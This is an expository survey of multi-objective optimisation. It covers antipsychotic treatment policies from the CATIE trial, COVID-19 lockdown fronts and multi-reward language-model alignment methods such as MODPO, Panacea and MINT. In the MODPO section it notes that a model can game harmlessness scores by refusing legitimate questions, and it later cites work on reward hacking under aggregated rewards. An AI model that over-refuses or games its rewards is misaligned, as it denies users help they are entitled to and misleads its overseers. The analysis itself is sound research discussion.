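Data from patients give a better idea than benchmarks of how many options each rule removes in practice, because the designers of a benchmark choose the shape of the front and so decide how many policies a weighted sum will miss. The main example is a series of papers on drugs for schizophrenia. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2010) proposes taking data from a trial that compares treatments, computing a policy based on patients' features, and giving the policy to a clinician.

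The data come from the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE), an 18-month study of 1,460 patients. Most started on olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone or perphenazine, chosen at random with equal probability. Patients could later stop taking the first drug and enter a second phase. Those whose symptoms had not improved enough had an even chance of receiving clozapine or one of three drugs from the first phase. Those with unacceptable side effects were randomly assigned one of four drugs from the first phase.

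### A best drug for every weighting

In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) work out which weights on symptoms and side effects make each drug best. They argue against asking each patient for her weights and computing one treatment from them, because accurate answers are hard to get and a single recommendation does not tell her whether slightly different weights would have changed it. If a patient's weights are close to a point where the best drug changes, two drugs do about equally well for her, and she and her doctor can decide by cost or dosing schedule.

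Their schizophrenia example has three objectives: fewer symptoms, less weight gain and better quality of life. The method extends fitted Q-iteration, which estimates values by regression from a fixed set of records and works backwards from the last decision. With two phases, it goes as follows:

1. For each objective, fit a regression that predicts the final outcome from a patient's features and her second drug.
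2. For each patient, use these predictions to find the best second drug, and its weighted sum, at every weighting.
3. Fit a regression that predicts these best sums from the patient's features at the start of the trial and her first drug.

The first step needs only one regression per objective. Least-squares coefficients are linear in the outcomes, so the coefficients for any weighting are the weighted average of those for the separate objectives.

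For the second step, Lizotte and colleagues give an example with two objectives and four treatments, whose predicted outcomes for one patient are (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.4). If the first objective has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1 - w$, then (0.2, 0.7) is best up to $w = 1/4$, (0.5, 0.6) is best between $w = 1/4$ and $w = 4/7$, and (0.8, 0.2) is best above that, while (0.3, 0.4) is never best.

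The third step is harder because the best sum bends at each switching point, and patients have different switching points. But between neighbouring points on the combined list, every patient's best sum is a straight line, so the regression only needs fitting at the listed weights. With 100 patients and four second-phase drugs, there are at most 302 such weights. Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm would pair every vector from one future state with every vector from another, so its work grows as a product over the future states, whereas this method's grows as a sum. With three objectives, the program divides the triangle of weightings into smaller triangles where all the sums are linear.

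Regression also removes the convexity in the weights that the exact algorithms rely on. Suppose a regression line passes through two patients with severity scores of 0 and 1. For a patient with a score of 2, it predicts twice the second patient's value minus the first's. Because of the minus sign, the prediction bends downwards wherever the first patient's best sum bends upwards as the weights change, so the estimated best sum is no longer convex. Barrett and Narayanan's sets of vectors cannot represent such a function, and the stopping rule of optimistic linear support, which assumes convexity, would not be safe.

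Lizotte and colleagues call a drug "dominated" for a patient if no weighting of the objectives makes it best, and "globally dominated" if this holds for every patient. They suggest leaving globally dominated drugs off a formulary, the list of drugs that a health service makes available. This would exclude a drug that is a decent compromise for everyone but best for nobody. They also caution that the method only estimates which drugs are dominated, and that assessing the uncertainty of the result would require further statistical work.

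### The case for keeping a moderate drug

Lizotte later argued that the method he had helped to develop removes too many treatments. In *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, Lizotte and Laber (2016) consider four hypothetical drugs with expected scores of (1, 9), (9, 1), (4.9, 4.9) and (4.6, 4.6) on two objectives. One of the first two drugs scores highest at every weighting of the objectives, so a convex coverage set omits the two moderate drugs. Lizotte and Laber would also show the doctor (4.9, 4.9), because a drug that is moderate on both objectives gives the patient a quite different option.

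They also reject the assumption that a patient's preference weights stay the same throughout. A patient who has gained a lot of weight on her first drug may care more about side effects when she chooses the second.

An even lottery over the first two drugs averages (5, 5), which is better on both objectives than the compromise's (4.9, 4.9). For coin bets, this was a reason to discard the compromise, but here the lottery would give each patient one extreme or the other. CATIE assigned drugs at random in order to compare them. A doctor who later treats a patient can ask about the patient's preferences and may know about an allergy, so choosing at random would ignore useful information. Lizotte and Laber call their policies "non-deterministic" to mean that they leave several drugs for a person to choose from, not that they pick one at random.

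However, (4.9, 4.9) is itself an average over patients. If the drug works very well for half of them and badly for the rest, taking it is a gamble too, and the regressions would not show this because they estimate only means.

### Differences too small to matter

The fourth drug, (4.6, 4.6), is Pareto-dominated by (4.9, 4.9). Lizotte and Laber would sometimes keep it anyway, because a difference of 0.3 may have no clinical meaning and the patient may be allergic to the better drug. They also want to remove drugs that gain a trivial amount on one objective and lose a lot on another, which Pareto dominance keeps. Their rule of practical domination does both. A drug $e$ eliminates a drug $d$ if

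$$V_i^d \leq V_i^e + \Delta_i \;\text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad V_i^d < V_i^e - \Delta_i \;\text{ for some } i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the smallest difference on objective $i$ that matters.

The rule has an awkward flaw, which is that adding a drug to the list can eliminate another even when the added drug is itself eliminated. Suppose three drugs score (4.9, 4.9), (3, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6), and both thresholds are 0.5. The first drug eliminates the second and the second eliminates the third, but the first does not eliminate the third, whose second score is 0.7 higher. A doctor with only the first and third drugs would therefore keep both, but adding the second would leave her with only the first.

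Lizotte and Laber therefore use a stricter version, strong practical domination, in which $e$ dominates $d$ only if $d$ is no better than $e$ on any objective and worse by more than $\Delta_i$ on at least one. All three drugs now stay. The system can attach a warning about bad trade-offs to any drug that only the original rule would remove.

### How many of the five drugs remain

An earlier paper by Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (2012), had applied a similar idea to CATIE data, but its method could handle only two treatments and two decisions. The 2016 method allows any number of both. Lizotte and Laber used it to recommend a first drug on the basis of two objectives, symptoms and body mass index. Each score is 100 minus the patient's percentile at the end, measured against the patients who entered the trial, and they set the threshold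 for a meaningful difference at 2.5 points. The averages below are over the patient states in the data:

| Rule | Drugs kept, out of five | Drugs removed | States that lose at least one drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best under some fixed weighting | 2.26 | 2.74 | 100% |
| Pareto dominance | 4.14 | 0.86 | 68% |
| Strong practical domination, without the drugs that carry a warning | 4.30 | 0.70 | 55% |
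| Strong practical domination, whatever treatment follows | 2.56 | 2.44 | 100% |

For many patients, the fixed-weight method kept only olanzapine, which did better on symptoms, and ziprasidone, which did better on weight. These two eliminated the moderate drugs, just as (9, 1) and (1, 9) eliminate moderate options.

In moving from weighted sums to Pareto dominance, Lizotte and Laber also stopped assuming that patients keep the same weights in both phases. Some of the extra drugs may be on the list only because a patient could change her weights between phases, even if she always used a weighted sum. The difference between 2.26 and 4.14 drugs therefore does not measure how many treatments are unsupported. Separating the two effects would take another run that changed only one assumption.

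A first choice from one good plan can turn out badly if the second choice comes from another, a problem that also affects Pareto Q-learning. The rules in the second and third rows of the table keep a drug if at least one later plan makes it undominated. The rule in the last row keeps a drug only if every later plan that the method considers makes it undominated. This protects patients from a poor second choice but leaves about 1.7 fewer drugs to choose from, and in principle it can leave none.

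There were too many possible later plans to consider them all. For patients who switched because of side effects, there were more than $10^{124}$ ways to assign each an acceptable second drug. Lizotte and Laber considered only the assignments that could result from running fitted Q-iteration on some single reward, which left 1,213. For patients who switched because of symptoms, the same restriction reduced 1,048,576 assignments to 98. (The larger number is $2^{20}$, so both options were open for just 20 patients.) Finding these assignments took less than a minute, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of patient features in the regression.

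The counts also depend on noisy estimates. With five drugs and 1,460 patients, an average of fewer than 300 patients started on each drug, so whether a drug with a small disadvantage stays could depend on chance. Lizotte and Laber planned to include this uncertainty in later work.

They argue that if two rules are both acceptable, a designer should prefer the one that leaves more choice. Their results do not test this assumption. A rule that kept all five drugs would offer the most choice. They counted the options that the trial data leave open under each rule but did not give the lists to doctors, so nobody knows whether patients would do better if their doctor saw four drugs instead of two. A study could test this by giving some doctors the short list and others the long one, then comparing their patients' outcomes and satisfaction.

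*Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023) estimates patients' preferences from what they report, including their satisfaction at the end of treatment. One of its tests is a simulation based on the first phase of CATIE, with two groups of drugs, two outcomes and about 200 patients. The test assumes that the model linking preferences to reports has the right form. If that form were wrong, a patient could get a recommendation based on the wrong preference weights, whereas a set of candidate policies would leave the choice to the patient.

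### Screening on a fixed budget

A health service that chooses one policy for a whole population may have a budget instead of weights on its objectives. *An Evolutionary Algorithm to Personalize Stool-Based Colorectal Cancer Screening* searches for undominated screening policies, scored by cost and by quality-adjusted life years (years of life, with years in poor health counting for less). Policy makers can then pick the most beneficial policy within their budget.

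A convex coverage set may not contain the best single policy for a given budget. Suppose three screening policies cost 0, 60 and 100 and gain 0, 50 and 100 life years. The middle policy is not the best under any weighted sum of cost and life years, but it is the best single policy for a budget of 80. Offering the most expensive policy to a random 80 per cent of people would also cost 80 and would gain 80 life years. The planner wants the best average because it determines the total for the population, but one person in five would get no screening.

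### Leaving lockdown in Belgium

Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning*, studied how Belgium could have left its first lockdown. They used an existing epidemic model fitted to Belgian hospital admissions and antibody surveys. It divides people into ten age groups and tracks how many in each are susceptible, infected, in hospital, recovered or dead.

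The simulation begins on 1 March 2020 and imposes the lockdown from 14 March to 4 May. From then until the end of August, the policy sets the share of normal work, school and leisure contacts allowed each week. One objective is to limit hospital admissions, or infections in some runs, and the other is to limit the contacts people lose, a rough measure of the burden on society.

Reymond and colleagues adapted Pareto Conditioned Networks to continuous actions. The network outputs three numbers between 0 and 1, one per type of contact, and adds random noise to them only during training.

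It found more than 100 policies, ranging from almost no restrictions to very strict ones. Together they dominated nearly all of the 100 constant-restriction policies that Reymond and colleagues used for comparison. In the middle of the range, some learned policies avoided more than 20,000 hospital admissions for the same loss of contacts by easing restrictions gradually over the summer.

A government would have fewer distinct options than there are policies. Policies 60 to 140, more than half of those plotted, all continue the lockdown at first and then relax it, and differ only in when and how fast. These differences still matter, because the policies lead to between 0 and 40,000 admissions, but a minister might prefer to see only a handful of the policies.

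Reymond and colleagues criticize an earlier COVID-19 study for using weighted sums. However, they do not report whether any of their own policies is unsupported, and they compare their policies only with the constant restrictions. Their study therefore gives no evidence that a weighted sum would have missed any of these policies.

The scores on the front can also be too optimistic, because they come from single recorded runs. In the version of the model with random infections, the recorded scores for infections looked better than in the version without randomness, and Reymond and colleagues attribute this to lucky runs. When they ran the policies trained on hospital admissions again, the average shortfall from the promised result was 0.7 per cent of the scale without randomness and 2.4 per cent with it. In admissions, that is about 1,059 and 3,633. (The paper lists these two figures in the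 reverse order, but they are proportional to the percentages only this way round.)

Some policies with few hospital admissions lifted restrictions before the epidemic was over, and infections began to climb again at the end of August. Few of the newly infected people reached hospital before the simulation stopped, so the policies scored well. Reymond and colleagues found other policies with similar scores that did not cause a new wave. An approximate front that includes only one policy from each group with similar scores could omit the safer one.

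## Experiments on language models trained on several rewards

A language model answers many prompts and samples each reply at random, whereas a country follows only one plan for leaving lockdown. The model can therefore treat two groups equally on average even if every reply suits only one of them. Most experiments on language models measure averages, so they provide little evidence of whether a model gives replies that both groups can accept.

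### Reward models, weights and a penalty

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it so that people like its replies. For fine-tuning, they often use a reward model, a separate network that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies to score new replies. If there are several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, they can train one reward model for each, or one for each group of raters.

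Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, describe the usual way to combine the scores. For a given prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $y$ is a reply, $\mathbf{r}(y)$ lists its scores, $\mathbf{w}$ contains the weights and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over replies from the trained model $\pi$, measures how far training has moved the model. The penalty, with strength $\beta$, keeps the replies varied and makes training less likely to exploit errors in the reward models.

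Training on a weighted sum of the rewards is still standard. Researchers repeat the training with different weights and plot each model's average score on each reward, which gives a curve of trade-offs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) also uses a weighted sum, but trains a single model that receives the weights as an input.

### Three possible replies

Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) for two groups of users. The third reply, a compromise, has a weighted sum of 0.45 at every weighting, while the better of the other two always has at least 0.5, so no weighting makes the compromise best. A model trained perfectly on the weighted sum, without a penalty, would never give it.

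With a penalty, the best policy has a simple formula. Write $s(y) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(y)$ for the weighted sum. The objective is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[s(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

Now define a policy $\pi^*$ by

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{s(y')/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $s(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)) + \beta\log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel and leave

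$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy.

With equal weights, the three weighted sums are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45. If the starting model gives each reply a third of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the compromise has probability

$$\frac{e^{4.5}}{e^{5}+e^{5}+e^{4.5}} \approx 0.23.$$

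The model still gives the compromise 23 per cent of the time, although no weighting makes it best.

### What the penalty does and does not repair

The compromise survives only because the starting model already gave it. Its share has fallen from 33 to 23 per cent, and equal weights are the most favourable ones. With a weight of 0.6 on the first group, the shares are 74, 10 and 16 per cent. A weaker penalty also makes the compromise rarer. At equal weights its share is 31 per cent if $\beta$ is 0.5, but 4 per cent if $\beta$ is 0.02. (Only the ratio of the scores to $\beta$ matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.)

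Even if a starting model gives the compromise 90 per cent of the time and each of the other replies 5 per cent of the time, training with equal weights would lower the compromise's share to about 85 per cent. The penalty slows this decline but does not reverse the ranking that causes it.

The penalty removes the jump between extremes as the first group's weight passes 0.5. If the starting model is uniform, the penalty is the same as CAPQL's bonus for random choice, apart from a constant.

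The penalty also keeps the compromise among the model's possible replies, so a developer can select it later. For example, a developer could draw four replies from the model that gives the compromise 23 per cent of the time, then show the user the one whose lower score is highest. The probability that at least one of the four is the compromise is $1 - 0.767^4$, or about 65 per cent.

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trains models for selection among several sampled replies. The experiment used Alpaca 7B, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the rewards and four sampled replies per prompt. Without selection, the new method did not beat weighted-sum training, which directly maximizes the weighted average of the rewards. With selection, it did better, which the paper attributes to more varied replies.

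### Balance on average and compromise in each reply

A developer who wants to treat both groups fairly might replace the weighted sum with a rule that protects whichever group does worse. The effect depends on whether the rule looks at average scores or at each reply. For the three replies, with a uniform starting model and a penalty of 0.1, the results are:

| Training | Share of compromise replies | Average score for each group | Replies worth nothing to one group |
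|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33% | 0.483 | 67% |
| Equal-weight sum | 23% | 0.488 | 77% |
| Maximize the lower of the two averages | 23% | 0.488 | 77% |
| Maximize the average of each reply's lower score | 98% | 0.451 | 2% |

The second and third rows are identical because the equal-weight policy already gives both groups the same average, and no policy can raise the lower average further without a larger penalty. *MPO* (2025) describes maximin training, which maximizes the lowest average, as equivalent in general to weighted-sum training at the least favourable weights.

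The last row replaces $s(y)$ in the formula with the lower of the reply's two scores, which is 0.45 for the compromise and 0 for the other two replies. The model now mostly produces the compromise, and each group's average falls by 0.037. This is the earlier distinction between the utility of an average return and the average utility of single runs, applied to a language model.

A minimum level for each group works the same way. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes maximizing one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds, and tests this on models with 1.3 billion parameters. A threshold on averages need not produce compromise replies. In the example, suppose the second group must average at least 0.45 and there is no penalty. The best policy for the first group then gives that group's favourite reply 55 per cent of the time and the second group's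 favourite 45 per cent, and never gives the compromise.

### Rewarded soups and MODPO

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, looked for a way to trace the curve of trade-offs between rewards with less training. They trained one copy of a language model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then averaged the copies' parameters. With two rewards, changing the proportions in the average gives a range of models from only two training runs.

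Rame and colleagues used LLaMA-7B to summarize texts, answer questions, write film reviews and act as an assistant. Most tasks had two reward models, and one version of the assistant task had four. For summaries, one reward model judged completeness and the other factual accuracy. For comparison, they also trained models directly on weighted sums of the rewards.

The two methods performed almost equally. On news summaries the area between the curve and an ideal point was 0.367 for the averaged models and 0.340 for weighted-sum training. On Reddit posts the figures were 1.176 and 1.186. (Rame and colleagues call this area hypervolume, but here a lower number is better.)

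The curves of averaged models also lay above the straight line between the two specialized models. Choosing randomly between the specialists would reach a point on that line, so averaging their parameters did better. This is some evidence against a large dent. Rame and colleagues never trained the averaged models on a weighted sum, so these models could have landed in a dent that weighted sums miss, but they did not cover noticeably more of the trade-offs than models trained on weighted sums. Small dents between neighbouring points could still exist, and Rame and colleagues acknowledge that the true front is unknown. All the scores are averages over test prompts, so they do not show how often a summary was both complete and accurate.

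Zhou and colleagues' method, MODPO, keeps the weighted sum but replaces reinforcement learning with an extension of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. DPO inverts the formula for the best policy. If $\pi$ is the best policy for some score, that score equals $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when DPO compares two replies to the same prompt, so the language model can take the place of a reward model. In MODPO, this comparison also includes the weighted differences in the other rewards.

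Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset in which people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained models at six weightings and with penalties of 0.1 and 0.5. MODPO's curves were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning, and each model took 4.0 hours of processor time, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. For long answers to questions, MODPO took 9.4 hours and reinforcement learning took 34.0.

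Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, possibly because a model can score well on it just by refusing to answer. A refusal is like the reply that scores (0, 1) in the example, which is harmless but useless to someone with a legitimate question. Zhou and colleagues measured averages, so a model in the middle of their curve might answer every prompt carefully, or it might refuse some and answer others recklessly.

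The experiment also cannot show what weighted sums miss, because MODPO and its main rival maximize the same weighted sum. Zhou and colleagues list their assumption that people's preferences combine linearly as a limitation, since it may not be true.

### Panacea's claim to recover the whole front

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, train a single model that accepts any weights. They insert the weights into a small adapter, a set of additional parameters attached to the network, and draw new weights for each batch of training data. They also claim that weighted sums recover the entire Pareto front under two conditions:

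- for every weighting, training reaches the highest possible weighted sum;
- the model can represent every probability distribution over replies.

As in the proof for stochastic policies in finite decision processes, the argument is that choosing randomly between two policies gives the average of their scores, so the Pareto front is convex.

One step in the proof needs correcting because the scores include the penalty, and the penalty of a mixture is not the average of the two penalties. In the three-reply example with $\beta = 0.1$, always giving the first reply scores (0.890, −0.110) after the penalty, and always giving the second scores (−0.110, 0.890). The average is (0.390, 0.390), but giving each reply half the time scores (0.459, 0.459) because this policy is closer to the starting model.

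The conclusion holds despite the error. On every objective, a mixture of two models always does at least as well as the average of their scores, so the Pareto front cannot curve inward. The same argument works for supervised training. For DPO, averaging the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, instead of the probabilities themselves, gives a model that also does at least as well as the average on every objective.

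So the claim is correct for average scores that include the penalty, if the conditions hold. Zhong and colleagues consider the conditions easy to meet, but no adapter of limited size can represent every distribution over replies hundreds of words long. Experiments are also needed to establish whether training reaches the best weighted sum. The penalty matters too, because without it the front in the example is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and every weighting except equal weights selects an endpoint.

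In the three-reply model, the compromise reply never becomes more common than it was at the start, even though the model can represent every distribution over the replies and weighted sums of the rewards recover its whole Pareto front. The theorem therefore does not guarantee compromise replies.

Zhong and colleagues compared Panacea with rewarded soups on BeaverTails. With reinforcement learning, Panacea's hypervolume (higher is better) was 915 on a LLaMA 1 model, against 517 for rewarded soups, and 840 on Llama 2, against 519. Panacea's curve also beat those of 11 models trained separately at 11 weightings. Exact training at each weighting would have given the best possible penalized sums, so either the separate models were poorly trained or Panacea moved further from the starting model. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning about one weighting helped with others.

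They also compared weighted sums with Chebyshev scalarization, using DPO:

| Starting model | Rewarded soups | Panacea, weighted sum | Panacea, Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 | 0.319 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Llama 2 | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.334 |

Chebyshev scalarization can reach points in non-convex parts of a Pareto front, but here it gave smaller hypervolumes than the weighted sum. This is consistent with a convex front, although the differences are small. The hypervolumes are based on the share of labelled pairs each model ranked correctly, not on replies it wrote.

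The comparison also applied the Chebyshev score to averages. Zhong and colleagues give a version for reinforcement learning that scores each reply separately. With an ideal point of (1, 1), equal weights and a penalty of 0.1, this version would raise the compromise's share in the example to 83 per cent. They found it less suitable because the highest possible reward is hard to determine, and they report no scores for it.

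### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model for groups of people who want different replies. The method sorts raters into groups by their choices and learns a reward model for each group. It then updates the language model at each training step to increase the reward of the group whose average reward is lowest.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Training GPT-2 with a single reward model fitted to all the data led to positive but long reviews, while the maximin method led to reviews that were both positive and short.

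A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the raters. Chakraborty and colleagues formed three pairs of groups with conflicting tastes and compared their method with a single reward model trained on data from both groups. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against the original one, as judged by GPT-4 according to each group's taste:

| Training | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
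|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| One reward model, ten A to one B | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The maximin method did much better for minorities than a reward model trained on lopsided data. But balancing the data alone closed about half of that gap for the first pair and roughly three quarters for the other two. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

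The experiment does not show that maximin is better than a weighted sum, because the single reward model is not a weighted sum of separate ones. With ten A raters to one B rater in the first pair, the single model predicted only 42 per cent of the minority's choices correctly, so it was already inaccurate for the minority before anyone trained a language model on it. A fairer comparison would use the same separate reward models for both methods, with equal weights in the weighted sum. The maximin rule also works on averages, and in the three-reply example it would give the same policy as equal weights.

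### Dents that researchers assume

Several later papers motivate new methods by arguing that weighted sums miss part of the front. *ParetoHqD* (2025) says only that fronts in language-model training may have dents. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) claims that the relation between a network's parameters and its scores is too irregular for fixed weights to reach every good policy, so it changes the weights during training. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that weighted sums produced an irregular curve, which it attributes to the non-convexity of networks with billions of parameters.

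The front can have no dents even when the scores depend irregularly on the model's parameters. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the first of the three replies with probability $\sin^2\theta$ and the second otherwise. Its average scores, $(\sin^2\theta, \cos^2\theta)$, rise and fall as $\theta$ changes, but they stay on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Irregularity can still make training fail, and the scores from a failed run can look like a dent when plotted.

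The Pareto front of a real network could still have a dent, because the network may be unable to represent a mixture of two policies that it can represent separately. A developer could then fill the dent by keeping two models and choosing one at random for each prompt. None of these papers establishes that a dent exists, which would require finding a model whose average scores lie below the line between two others and which no single model of the same kind dominates.

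*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compares its method with weighted DPO and other methods on BeaverTails. At high weights on harmlessness, its method gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness. Better curves like this don't prove that the other methods can't reach the same trade-off, because those methods may have ended up at a different point on the same front or trained less well.

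Some tasks involve little trade-off between objectives. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses Chebyshev scalarization to improve the software that lets a language model act as an agent. On one test of code security, a single version of that software was best on both objectives by the end of the search, so a weighted sum with any positive weights would have selected it.

### Nine ways to combine the rewards

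Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, ran a broader comparison of nine existing methods on Qwen models, including a weighted sum, a smooth Chebyshev score and several that adjust the weights during training. On mathematics problems, they rewarded accuracy, short answers and clarity.

The choice of starting model affected the results more than the choice of method. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine methods made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, seven methods improved all three objectives, only the weighted sum reduced accuracy, and the same method again failed to learn. Of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all but Qwen3-8B became less accurate.

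A dent cannot explain the results on Qwen2.5, since the Chebyshev score lost accuracy there too. Lu and Jiang instead explain such losses by how the rewards vary together across the model's current replies. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in objective $m$ is approximately

$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(r_m(y),\, s(y)\right),$$

where $s(y)$ is the combined score of a reply. An objective improves if replies with a high combined score also tend to do well on it.

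In the three-reply example, with equal weights and a uniform starting model, the covariance is about 0.00056 for each group. A penalty of 0.1 corresponds to a step of 10, so the predicted gain is 0.0056, close to the actual 0.0050. If $s(y)$ is the lower of the two scores, the covariance is −0.005, so both averages fall as the compromise becomes more common.

Lu and Jiang use the formula to raise an objective's weight whenever its covariance gets too low. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this gave a final accuracy of 0.435, compared with 0.358 for the weighted sum, though accuracy still ended 0.101 below its peak. Their methods that combine rewards score each reply, but Lu and Jiang report the average for each objective, so the results do not show how many replies were accurate, short and clear at once.

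### Choosing replies by their weakest score

A rule for individual replies can use both scores rather than only the lower one. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) proposes transforming each reward before adding them, so that improving an already high score counts for less. With square roots, for instance, the equal-weight sum is 0.67 for the compromise and 0.5 for each of the other two replies, and the compromise's share at a penalty of 0.1 rises to 73 per cent.

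Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, describe a family of such rules, the generalized means of two scores $a$ and $b$:

$$M_p(a,b) = \left(\frac{a^p + b^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lower score. In the three-reply example, the compromise is best when $p$ is below about 0.87. *Projection Optimization* (2025) develops training methods for a similar family of functions.

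MINT uses the extreme case, in which only the lower of a reply's two scores counts. For each turn in a conversation, it draws eight replies, and another language model scores each one for practical progress and for emotional quality. The reply whose lower score is highest becomes the preferred example for DPO, and the one whose lower score is lowest becomes the rejected example.

Tu and colleagues tested this on conversations that offer emotional support. The results are averages over 406 turns from 30 conversations that they had kept out of training:

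| | Practical progress | Emotional quality | Lower score in each reply | Gap in each reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before MINT | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| After MINT | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

This experiment measures how well each reply balances the two rewards. Before training, the average scores on the two rewards differed by only 0.06, but a typical reply's two scores differed by 0.26. The averages alone would have made the model look well balanced.

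About four fifths of the improvement, however, came from better replies overall rather than better balance. The lower of two scores equals their average minus half the gap between them. The average rose by 0.215, and the smaller gap added only 0.05. On price negotiations, where the lower score rose from 0.583 to 0.657, the smaller gap accounted for a bit more than a quarter of the gain.

The same language model chose the training examples and scored the results, so MINT may partly have learned that model's preferences. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adjusts weights during training, similarly warns that balancing rewards better does not make them valid.

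These figures also compare MINT with the model it started from rather than with the same training on weighted sums. Any sensible way of choosing the best of eight replies would probably have produced some of the gain. Tu and colleagues stored all the candidate replies with their scores, so they could use the weighted sums to build a second training set without rescoring the replies. Training a separate model on each set and comparing how many of their replies do well on both scores would show how much the choice of rule matters.

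## Arguments about which set to use when stakeholders disagree

Option 5 gives each stakeholder 2.35, but no weighting makes it the best of the six options. A designer who stores only a convex coverage set will therefore never offer it. Philosophers and economists have defended leaving out such options for different reasons, so someone who rejects one argument may still have to answer another.

### Levi's demand for a single weighting

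Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, compares two gambles with doing nothing. He gives two versions, which we can read as scores for two stakeholders:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | (55, −45) | (45, −55) |
| Gamble 2 | (−45, 55) | (−55, 45) |
| Do nothing | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Maximality keeps all three options in both versions, because no option beats another under every weighting. E-admissibility rejects doing nothing in version 1 but keeps it in version 2. In version 1, gamble 1 has a positive weighted sum if the first stakeholder's weight is above 0.45, and gamble 2 has one if it is below 0.55, so at least one gamble is always better than doing nothing. In version 2, both gambles have negative sums between 0.45 and 0.55, so doing nothing is best there. Levi objects that maximality ignores this difference because it depends only on the result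 of each pairwise comparison.

Levi also argues that just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible, nobody should choose an option that is best under none of the weightings still under consideration. He once allowed exceptions, but gave them up after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld, a co-author of the 2003 paper on pairwise comparisons discussed earlier.

The argument for excluding option 5 is strongest if one weighting is right but nobody knows it yet. For example, if the right weighting depends on tomorrow's price of pollution credits, some other option will beat option 5 whatever that price turns out to be. Levi thinks the same rule holds when several weightings remain permissible permanently. The rule is harder to accept for a group, because stakeholders who bargain may never adopt a weighting.

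Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, uses the difference between the rules to argue for maximality. Someone who is willing to order steak when the only alternative is fish, and when the only alternative is chicken, should still be willing to order it when all three are on the menu. E-admissibility violates this principle because it allows option 5 when the only alternative is option 2 or option 3, but not when all three are available.

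Levi accepts the violation. Different weightings defend option 5 against options 2 and 3, and no single one defends it against both.

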